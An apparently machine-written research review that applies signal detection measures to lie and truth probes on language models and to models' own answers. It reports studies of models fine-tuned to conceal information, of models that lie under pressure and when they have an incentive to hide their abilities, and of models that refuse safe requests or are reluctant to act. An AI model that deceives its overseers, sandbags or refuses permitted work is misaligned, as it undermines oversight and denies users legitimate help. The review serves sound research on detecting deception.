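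*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) could reproduce that performance only by copying a discrepancy in the released code. The original paper described a threshold that 1% of harmless replies would exceed, but the code used the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled across all the replies. When Cooney and colleagues computed the threshold as described, the hit rate on the role-play set fell from 96% to 73.2%.

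The token threshold was the more lenient of the two, which is surprising because averages vary less than individual tokens, so the token threshold would be expected to be stricter. Differences in reply length could explain this. A few very short replies with high averages could make up more than 1% of the replies but far less than 1% of the tokens.

The correction changed only the operating point and left every reply's score unchanged, so the ranking, the ROC curve and the AUROC stayed the same. The z-value of the hit rate fell from 1.75 to 0.62, so the threshold rose by 1.13 standard deviations of the deceptive replies' scores. If the harmless replies' scores were normal with the same spread, the original threshold would have flagged about 12% of them, compared with 1% at the corrected threshold.

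Combining each hit rate with the intended 1% false-alarm rate would give a d' of 4.1 before the correction and 2.9 after it, wrongly suggesting a large loss of sensitivity. Even the second figure would not measure sensitivity to lying, because the hits come from role-play and the false alarms from Alpaca, so a probe that detected role-play would also score well. Measuring sensitivity to lying requires honest and deceptive replies from the same setting.

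Cooney and colleagues also tested probes on versions of two Qwen models that they had fine-tuned to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender. One probe followed Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method, and the other read the activations as the model answered "Did you lie?" Each threshold was set to flag 1% of Alpaca replies. The table compares the probes' balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the correct rejection rate, with the best value their AUROC allows under the standard model.

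| Probe | Lies | AUROC | Best balanced accuracy | Actual balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill method | Prompted | .91 | .83 | .85 |
| Goldowsky-Dill method | Trained | .75 | .68 | .52 |
| "Did you lie?" | Prompted | .87 | .79 | .81 |
| "Did you lie?" | Trained | .75 | .68 | .65 |

These figures summarize groups of models, so the comparison is rough, but the two probes ranked the trained lies equally well and only one had near-chance accuracy. A strict threshold would be enough to cause the near-chance accuracy. With an AUROC of .75 and a false alarm rate of 1%, the standard model predicts a hit rate of 9% and a balanced accuracy of .54.

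The prompted lies show the opposite problem. With an AUROC of .91, a false alarm rate of 1% would give a balanced accuracy of about .66, well below the actual .85. The threshold was probably much more lenient on these replies than on Alpaca, because the honest replies also scored higher.

### Other thresholds carried to new text

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) calls a threshold's ability to keep its intended false alarm rate on new harmless text "calibration transfer". In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), a study of probes for unsafe prompts, a threshold set for 5% false alarms on one collection of harmless prompts produced 27% on XSTest, whose safe prompts resemble unsafe ones, and 31% when the probe was transferred from a different model. These increases correspond to a shift of a little over one standard deviation.

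Setting the threshold on harmless prompts from the same source as the test prompts brought the rate back to about 5%. This would work for any score, including a useless one, so it isn't evidence of a good probe. The hit rate at that threshold is more informative, and it was 86% for the model's own difference-of-means probe, 81% for the transferred one and 51% for logistic regression probes.

For truth probes, the most detailed evidence comes from Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They trained probes on textbook-style medical questions with right and wrong answers, then tested them on the same held-out facts in four styles. AUROC fell by about .10 on average in the three new styles. For Llama-3-8B, the most accurate cutoff ranged from .04 to 1.00, compared with the probe's training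 cutoff of .50.

Mishra and colleagues report accuracy and F1 at the .50 cutoff. (F1 combines the hit rate with the share of "correct" verdicts that are right.) On a balanced set, these two numbers determine the hit rate, H = F1 × (1 − accuracy)/(1 − F1), and the false alarm rate, FA = H + 1 − 2 × accuracy. From there we can calculate d' and c:

| Style | AUROC | H | FA | d' | c | Best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
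| Textbook | .81 | .74 | .26 | 1.29 | 0 | .64 |
| Patient | .73 | .51 | .22 | 0.80 | 0.37 | .97 |
| Clinical note | .68 | .84 | .65 | 0.61 | −0.69 | 1.00 |
| Colloquial | .70 | .45 | .19 | 0.75 | 0.50 | .04 |

Both sensitivity and criterion changed. The probe accepted 26% of wrong answers in textbook style and 65% in the style of clinical notes. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers per style, sampling error on c is about ±0.2, too small to explain these differences. The direction of the shift varied by model. The same calculation gives a c of −0.8 for clinical notes with Qwen2.5-7B and +1.5 with Gemma-3-4B.

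The researchers chose the best layer separately for each style, so some of the shift may come from comparing different probes. The best cutoffs also make the practical problem look larger than it is. Many of the probe's probabilities were close to 0 or 1, where a large change in cutoff may reclassify few answers, and moving to the best cutoff raised Llama's accuracy by only 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. The best cutoff isn't a reliable sign of bias either. In the patient style, the probe already leaned towards "incorrect" at a cutoff of .50, yet the best cutoff was even higher.

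Changing the threshold can't correct for a probe that ranks examples less accurately in a new context. When Mishra and colleagues moved their probes to a different collection of medical exam questions, AUROC fell by .21, to between .52 and .60. The probes in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) averaged an AUROC of .99 on the type of lie they were trained on and .67 on new types. Under the standard model, with equal numbers of lies and honest replies, no threshold could exceed about 62% accuracy at an AUROC of .67.

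*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that truth probes worked across most kinds of truth but failed on sycophantic lies and on lies told where the usual expectation of honesty was inverted. These failures, and those of deception probes on the confounder tests, make it unsafe to assume that a poor result on new data is only a threshold problem.

### The same statement in different contexts

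A passage that supports a statement should raise the statement's truth score, and an unrelated passage should not change it. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested both cases with school science questions. For example, the model read a question about when New York has its shortest period of daylight, the premise that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and then a proposed answer.

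They scored each proposed answer twice, once followed by "correct" and once by "incorrect". They then combined the two probabilities as Burns and colleagues do, so anything that raises both equally cancels out. They also centered the activations and fitted the logistic probe without an intercept.

One logistic probe for Llama-2-7B, trained without premises, gave answers an average probability of .50 when no premises were present. With relevant premises, the average rose to .78 for answers that the premises supported and fell to .24 for answers that they contradicted. This was not a criterion shift, because the scores moved in opposite directions and so increased the separation between right and wrong answers.

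Irrelevant text also changed the scores. Premises made of random characters moved them about as much as the real premises did, and unrelated premises moved them about 90% as much. When Schouten and colleagues trained the probe with premises present, both figures fell to between 50% and 60%. These figures measure the size of each change but not its direction, so we can't tell whether irrelevant text shifted all the scores together or changed their ranking.

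*How Context Shapes Truth* measured how context changes the direction and length of a model's truth vectors at each layer. If such a vector runs from the average false activation to the average true one, rotating it by an angle θ and scaling its length by m multiplies the gap between a fixed difference-of-means probe's average true and false scores by m cos θ. Lengthening the vector widens the gap, rotating it narrows the gap, and a rotation of more than 90° reverses the order of the averages. Any shift the two averages share cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, so the vector contains no information about the criterion.

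Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B using basic yes/no questions. When they told the model that it was "opposite day", when it should give the opposite of the real answer, the probe's ranking reversed and factual answers scored lower than non-factual ones. After they added opposite-day examples to the training set, the new probe ranked factual answers higher with or without the instruction.

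Next, they gave the model scripts of conversations as if it had taken part in them. One was about whether the model was conscious, and in another the model praised the power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. For each question in a set, they subtracted the non-factual answer's score from the factual answer's score, then added up the differences. The total stayed positive throughout for basic science questions, but it became negative for questions on the topic of the conversation, so the ranking of those answers had reversed overall.

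This difference would stay the same if the scores of both answers shifted equally, so Lampinen and colleagues also plotted the two answers separately. In the conversation about consciousness, all the scores moved somewhat towards "non-factual". A lower threshold could correct for that shift on the basic questions, but it could not help with the questions about consciousness, because non-factual answers now tended to score higher than factual ones.

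The model's answers changed too. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions but was still 95% on the general factual questions. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role-play, not as a lasting change in what the model knows. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the scores flipped back and forth with the side the model was taking. Science fiction stories had a much weaker effect. A threshold set on isolated questions could be reasonable at the start of a conversation but useless for some topics a few turns later.

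### When lies are rare

A change in the base rate affects how far anyone can trust a flag, even if the scores stay the same. For example, a lie detector that flags 90% of lies and 5% of honest statements has a d' of 2.93, which corresponds to an AUROC of .98. The table shows its results for 10,000 statements.

| Share of lies | Lies flagged | Honest statements flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
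| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The hit rate, false alarm rate, d', c and AUROC are the same in every row. The last column is called precision. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which uses probes to find errors in models' tool calls, also reports the area under the curve of precision against the hit rate. Random guessing gives an area equal to the base rate, so the paper divides each area by the base rate when it compares models. Similarly, a precision of 15% at a base rate of 1% is poor if each flag leads to an accusation, but it is 15 times the precision of choosing statements at random.

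Moving the threshold helps when lies become rarer, because the best criterion becomes stricter. If one statement in a hundred is a lie, and scores for lies and honest statements are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flags 0.7% of honest statements would still catch 68% of lies, and about half of the statements it flags would be lies.

Base rates can vary widely, even within one research project. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) put models under pressure to lie and found overall lie rates from 20% to 42% across models. In scenarios that gave models an incentive to hide their abilities, every model lied more than 76% of the time. If the lie rate were 20%, about 82% of the flags from the detector in the table would be correct. At a lie rate of 76%, about 98% would be. Hopkins and colleagues balanced their test data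 and reported AUROC to keep badly chosen thresholds from affecting the results.

Dishonest replies may also be scarce in the training data. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on 1 to 10 dishonest replies. Using 340 honest replies, rather than as few as there were dishonest ones, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of .055. With 50 to 150 dishonest replies, the gain was only .007. Extra examples of the common class can therefore improve the probe's direction when the rare class is very small.

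Tyagi and Heimersheim trained their linear probes with equal total weight on the two classes. As argued earlier, this puts the intercept roughly where a balanced training set would. If one in a hundred replies is dishonest when the probe is in use, an output of .50 from a well-specified probe means a 1% chance of dishonesty, and an output of .99 means an even chance. Tyagi and Heimersheim did not test this, because their test sets were balanced and they reported AUROC and the hit rate at a 1% false-alarm rate.

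Those two measures can move in opposite directions. In a parallel spam experiment, the researchers trained probes on emails and tested them on text messages. With 1 to 10 spam examples, adding more ordinary emails raised AUROC by .012 but lowered the hit rate at a 1% false alarm rate by .031. The differences are small, but a monitor for rare events would operate at low false alarm rates, where the hit rate fell.

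Setting a strict threshold also takes a large sample of harmless text. Among 1,000 harmless replies, only 10 exceed a 1% threshold, so the true false alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. Unnoticed lies in the sample also push the threshold too high. Suppose 1% of the sample is unnoticed lies, and the threshold for the detector in the table is set to flag the top 1% of the sample. Many of the replies above the threshold would be lies, and the hit rate would be about 61%, compared with 73% if the sample were clean.

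## Signal detection measures applied to models' own answers

When a language model has to answer "True" or "False", it already has a threshold, because it normally gives whichever answer has the higher probability. A criterion therefore has a natural meaning for a model's answers, and researchers who report both d' and c for language models have mostly calculated them from the models' answers. No truth-probe study seems to report both measures for the probe itself. The closest is Laubrock's *Represented but misread* (2026), which reports d' for probes and answers on the same texts but c only for the answers.

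### Probes and answers on the same texts

Laubrock tested six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, before and after the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the main task, the models judged whether a person or an AI wrote each German text. The score was the log probability of the answer "AI" minus that of "human", averaged over both orders of the options.

Probes separated the texts much better than the answers did. On newspaper articles, the probes' median d' was 2.66, while the post-trained Qwen3-8B's answers had a d' of −1.01. A reluctance to answer "AI" can't explain the negative value, because it would not change how the texts rank. Features of human writing must have made the model more likely to answer "AI".

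Probes could fail in the same way. The probes that Laubrock trained on the newspaper articles had a d' of about −0.5 on chat messages, because some features that marked AI text in the articles marked human text in the chats. Even a probe with a high d' may have detected only the wording, since a classifier that used only word frequencies had a d' of 1.73 on the chats, compared with a median of 1.35 for probes.

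Laubrock repeated the comparison with Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities. Probes separated true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model. Several base models' direct answers did not separate them this well until after post-training. Low sensitivity in a model's answers is thus weak evidence that its activations lack the information.

We can learn only a limited amount about probes from studies of models' answers, because an answer is the model's own response to a question, while a probe's score is a readout that a researcher builds by choosing a layer, a token and a training set. Users of a model that is biased toward answering "True" will see more false statements labeled as true, but a researcher whose probe gives scores that are too high overall can raise the threshold without changing the model.

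A model's criterion also depends on the order in which the question lists the options. Before post-training, OLMo 2 answered "AI" for 89% of the chat messages with one order and for none of them with the other. Laubrock also varied the base rate stated in the prompt, telling the models that AI had written either 20% or 80% of the texts. For an ideal observer, the log odds of "AI" would differ between the two prompts by ln(.8/.2) − ln(.2/.8), or 2.77. The base models shifted by less than this, as people tend to do when signals become rarer, while most post-trained models shifted by more.

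### Temperature, accuracy and AUROC

Temperature controls how often a model picks a word other than its most probable one. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether raising it works like changing the payoffs for a human observer, which should move the criterion c without changing sensitivity. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, giving 168,000 answers. Correct answers were the signal, and each answer's score was the average log probability of its tokens.

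Sensitivity changed with temperature. When Cacioli raised the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 for the base version of Llama-3-8B, AUROC on one set of questions rose from .75 to .86 and the criterion c rose from −2.51 to −1.43, while accuracy fell from 59% to 34%.

Raising the temperature can raise AUROC without the model learning anything, because AUROC here compares a model's right answers with its own wrong ones, and temperature changes which answers fall into each group. At the low temperature, 41 of every 100 answers were wrong, and at the high temperature 66 were. Suppose the 25 extra errors came from random word choices with such low log probabilities that they scored below every right answer, while the original 41 still gave an AUROC of .75. The overall AUROC would then be (41 × .75 + 25 × 1)/66, or about .84, because the extra errors are easy to detect. A truth probe's AUROC on a model's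 own answers could rise for the same reason.

Scoring errors may also have contributed. Software marked an answer right if it closely matched a listed one, and a human check of 1,200 judgments found that it marked 30.1% of right answers wrong. Cacioli argues that these errors lower the estimates of sensitivity uniformly, but their effect depends on accuracy. If the software missed 30.1% of the base Llama's right answers at every temperature, about 62% of the answers it marked wrong at temperature 0.1 were actually right, compared with 22% at 2.0. Right answers in the "wrong" group pull AUROC towards .5, so AUROC would rise with temperature even if log probability separated right answers from wrong ones equally well at every temperature.

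The change in c is also hard to interpret, because the models did not output judgments of whether their answers were right. Cacioli sorted the log probabilities into bins with the same edges at every temperature. Answers at low temperatures tend to have higher log probabilities, which would make c more negative even if no threshold changed.

The z-ROC slopes were below 1 in all 42 conditions and as low as .52, so scores varied more among right answers than among wrong ones. Cacioli allowed for this by fitting d_a, but for two of the models the fitted values are inconsistent with AUROC. The table gives results at a temperature of 1.0, with d_a recalculated from AUROC in the third column.

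| Model | AUROC | d_a from AUROC | Fitted d_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base | .836 | 1.38 | 1.45 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | .773 | 1.06 | 1.39 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | .713 | 0.80 | 1.97 |

Cacioli concludes from the fitted values that Mistral discriminates better than Llama-3-Instruct, but AUROC ranks Llama-3-Instruct higher. Different binning lowers Mistral's fitted value to between 1.45 and 1.59, still far from 0.80, so the AUROC ranking is more trustworthy.

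Cacioli also had the models score fixed answers rather than ones they had just chosen. Log probability separated right answers from randomly chosen wrong ones with a d_a of 1.7 to 3.4, but d_a was about 0 in most conditions when the wrong answers were the model's own mistakes. These mistakes were fluent, while the listed right answers often used wording the model would not have chosen. A truth probe tested only on arbitrary falsehoods could likewise look more sensitive than it is.

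### Whether models act when they should

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, measured the criterion on a scale with the same zero for every model. They asked 44 open models whether using a particular tool was a wise choice in a given situation, and calculated the evidence for "Yes" by a rule. If v is the state of a room, with 0 as normal, and m is the tool's effect on it, the evidence is

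E = |v| − |v + m|

A very dry room has a v of −2 and a humidifier has an m of +2, so E is 2 and the right answer is "Yes". In a dangerously wet room, v is 3, so E for the same humidifier is 3 − 5 = −2 and the right answer is "No". Both questions require the same knowledge of humidifiers.

They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's answers:

P("Yes") = σ(a(E − τ))

The slope a measures sensitivity. The criterion is τ, the amount of evidence at which the curve crosses one half. A positive τ means the model answers "Yes" less often than the rule warrants. τ was positive for 18 of the 21 models with a well-determined τ.

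The curve fits the answers only roughly. The share of "Yes" answers jumped between E = −1 and E = 0 and was otherwise nearly flat. In 9 of the 21 models, this share never reached one half, so τ marks where the fitted curve crosses one half even though the observed share never does. Also, τ is not equivalent to c, because across models it was almost exactly a linear function of c/d'. Higher sensitivity therefore brings τ closer to zero even if c stays the same.

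A positive τ may mean that the model requires strong evidence before it recommends acting, or only that it is biased toward the word "No". To separate these causes, Dong and colleagues reversed the question, for example by asking whether using the tool was a mistake. "No" now meant acting, so a bias toward "No" made a model look too willing to act. If τ_d is the threshold on the evidence and b is the bias toward "No", the criterion is τ_d + b for the original question and τ_d − b for the reversed one. Comparing the two criteria separates τ_d from b, as in the perception experiment that swapped the meanings of the responses.

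| Model | Original τ | Reversed τ | Threshold (τ_d) | Preference for "No" (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-27b | 2.50 | 3.10 | 2.80 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.07 | −3.41 | −0.17 | 3.24 |
| GLM-4-32B | 2.56 | −4.28 | −0.86 | 3.42 |

Criteria beyond ±3 lie outside the range of the evidence, so only their signs are reliable. On the original question, all three models look reluctant to act, but only gemma-2-27b has a high threshold. The other two mostly answered "No" whichever way the question was phrased. Four of the 16 models tested had this pattern, and the other twelve were still reluctant to act after the correction.

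Dong and colleagues also moved the criterion by steering the models' activations. They found the steering direction by training a probe to predict each model's own "Yes" and "No" answers. On a separate benchmark about when to use tools, steering lowered c from 0.39 to −0.13 for Mistral-Small-24B, and all five models in the main test moved towards acting. They considered only steering strengths that kept d' within 25% of its original value, which partly explains why d' stayed stable.

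Better evidence comes from four models trained to imitate their own steered versions. On held-out questions, τ fell by between 1.0 and 4.4, with no significant change in a. AUROC on five other benchmarks changed by at most 0.012. For Qwen3-8B on one of these benchmarks, d' rose by 0.72 while AUROC fell by 0.012. Because the spreads were unequal, a large fall in c raised d' without improving discrimination.

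The shift in criterion was largely a preference for a particular answer word. After training, Qwen3-8B's share of answers in favor of acting rose by 30 percentage points on the original question but fell by 11 points on the reversed versions.

### Reversing the question for a truth probe

A truth probe has a similar ambiguity if it reads activations just before the model answers a question. Suppose a model reads a statement followed by either "Is this true?" or "Is this false?", and a researcher tests how well a probe with a fixed threshold identifies true statements. The table compares three hypothetical probes. The low-scoring truth reader gives every statement a score one standard deviation too low. The answer reader detects whether the model, which leans towards "No", is about to say "Yes".

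| Probe | "Is this true?" | "Is this false?" |
|---|---|---|
| Truth reader | d' = 2, c = 0 | d' = 2, c = 0 |
| Low-scoring truth reader | d' = 2, c = 1 | d' = 2, c = 1 |
| Answer reader | d' = 2, c = 1 | d' = −2, c = 1 |

Using only "Is this true?", the researcher could not tell the answer reader from the low-scoring truth reader. With "Is this false?", the answer reader's d' changes sign. Reversing its scores for that question would return d' to 2 and change c to −1. Dong and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3.5-27B, whose preference for "No" looked like a bias against calling statements true when the question was "Is this true?" and a bias toward calling them true when it was "Is this false?"

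Jayabahu separated these possibilities further in the secret-bit game by choosing two new letters for each prompt to stand for 0 and 1, so a probe could not identify the prescribed answer by detecting a particular letter. But the models almost always gave the prescribed answer, so a probe that seemed to track it may instead have been detecting the answer the model was about to give. Trials on which the model made a mistake would distinguish the two.

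The probe's direction may also depend on the question used to train it. When Dong and colleagues retrained their probe using a question about whether the tool would be "unwise", the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one in three of four models, with cosines between −.03 and .06.

### System prompts and refusal

Developers often try to make a model safer by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 72 system prompts on 13 models. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm, so a lower c means the model refuses more readily.

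Prompts that emphasized refusing had an average c of 0.30, compared with 0.55 for prompts that emphasized answering, and the difference had the same direction in every model. With a d' of 2.4, close to the overall average, this shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. More detailed instructions also made the models readier to refuse:

| Instructions | d' | c |
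|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.51 |
| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.44 |
| Explicit, with a rule for uncertain cases | 2.41 | 0.36 |

The differences in c were significant, but those in d' were not. d' was slightly higher for prompts that emphasized answering (2.46) than for those that emphasized evidence (2.25). Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated d' from a single pair of rates by assuming equal variance, so a difference this small could come from the criterion shift.

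The ranking of models is unreliable because three leading commercial models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, while the others answered 850. The prompts had similar effects when the researchers restricted all 13 models to the same 28 requests.

These values of d' measure how well refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones, not how well a model recognizes harm. If a model recognizes a dangerous request and offers a safe alternative, the analysis counts that as a miss. A truth probe's d' doesn't depend on the model's choice of response in this way. The labels may also contain errors, because another language model classified the responses and agreed with a human rater on only 69% of a sample of 105.

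Separating d' from c also requires both misses and false alarms. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged whether they had generated a word pair or read it. In the first experiment, every model recognized all the pairs it had generated, so the corrected hit rate was always about .997. Since z(.997) is 2.75, d' is 2.75 − z(FA) and c is −½[2.75 + z(FA)], which makes d' equal to 5.5 + 2c. d' and c therefore carry the same information, and models differ on them only because their false alarm rates differ. A probe that classifies every true statement correctly at a fixed threshold would have the same problem.

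### Models as lie detectors

Language models judging people's honesty can have a truth bias similar to that of human judges. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) collected 39,200 judgments from four models on 700 statements, about half of them lies. The models were right 54.6% of the time and called 58.3% of the statements true. With true statements as the signal, these figures imply a hit rate of .63 and a false alarm rate of .54, so d' is 0.24 and c is −0.21. For human judges in Bond and DePaulo's review, d' was 0.20 and c was −0.18.

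Markowitz and Levine asked the models to apply one of seven theories of deception, with or without passages from the relevant literature. Average accuracy ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8%, but the share of statements called true ranged from 32.2% to 88.1%. The highest share came from truth-default theory, which holds that people normally assume others are honest. The lowest came from the verifiability approach, which treats checkable details as a sign of honesty. Markowitz and Levine conclude that the theories changed response bias but had little effect on discrimination.

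Judges with similar accuracy can differ in sensitivity when their biases differ this much. At 58% accuracy, a judge that calls 88.1% of statements true has a d' of 0.92 under the standard model, while one that calls 32.2% true has a d' of 0.45. The study reports accuracy and rates but not d', so its results don't establish that sensitivity stayed the same.

Averaging also hid large differences between kinds of lie. On one set of interviews with students who denied cheating, models applying interpersonal deception theory were right 32% of the time without the passages and 29% with them. With equal numbers of truths and lies, an accuracy below 50% means the false alarm rate exceeds the hit rate, so d' is negative whatever the bias. Models applying other theories reached up to 73% accuracy on the same interviews.
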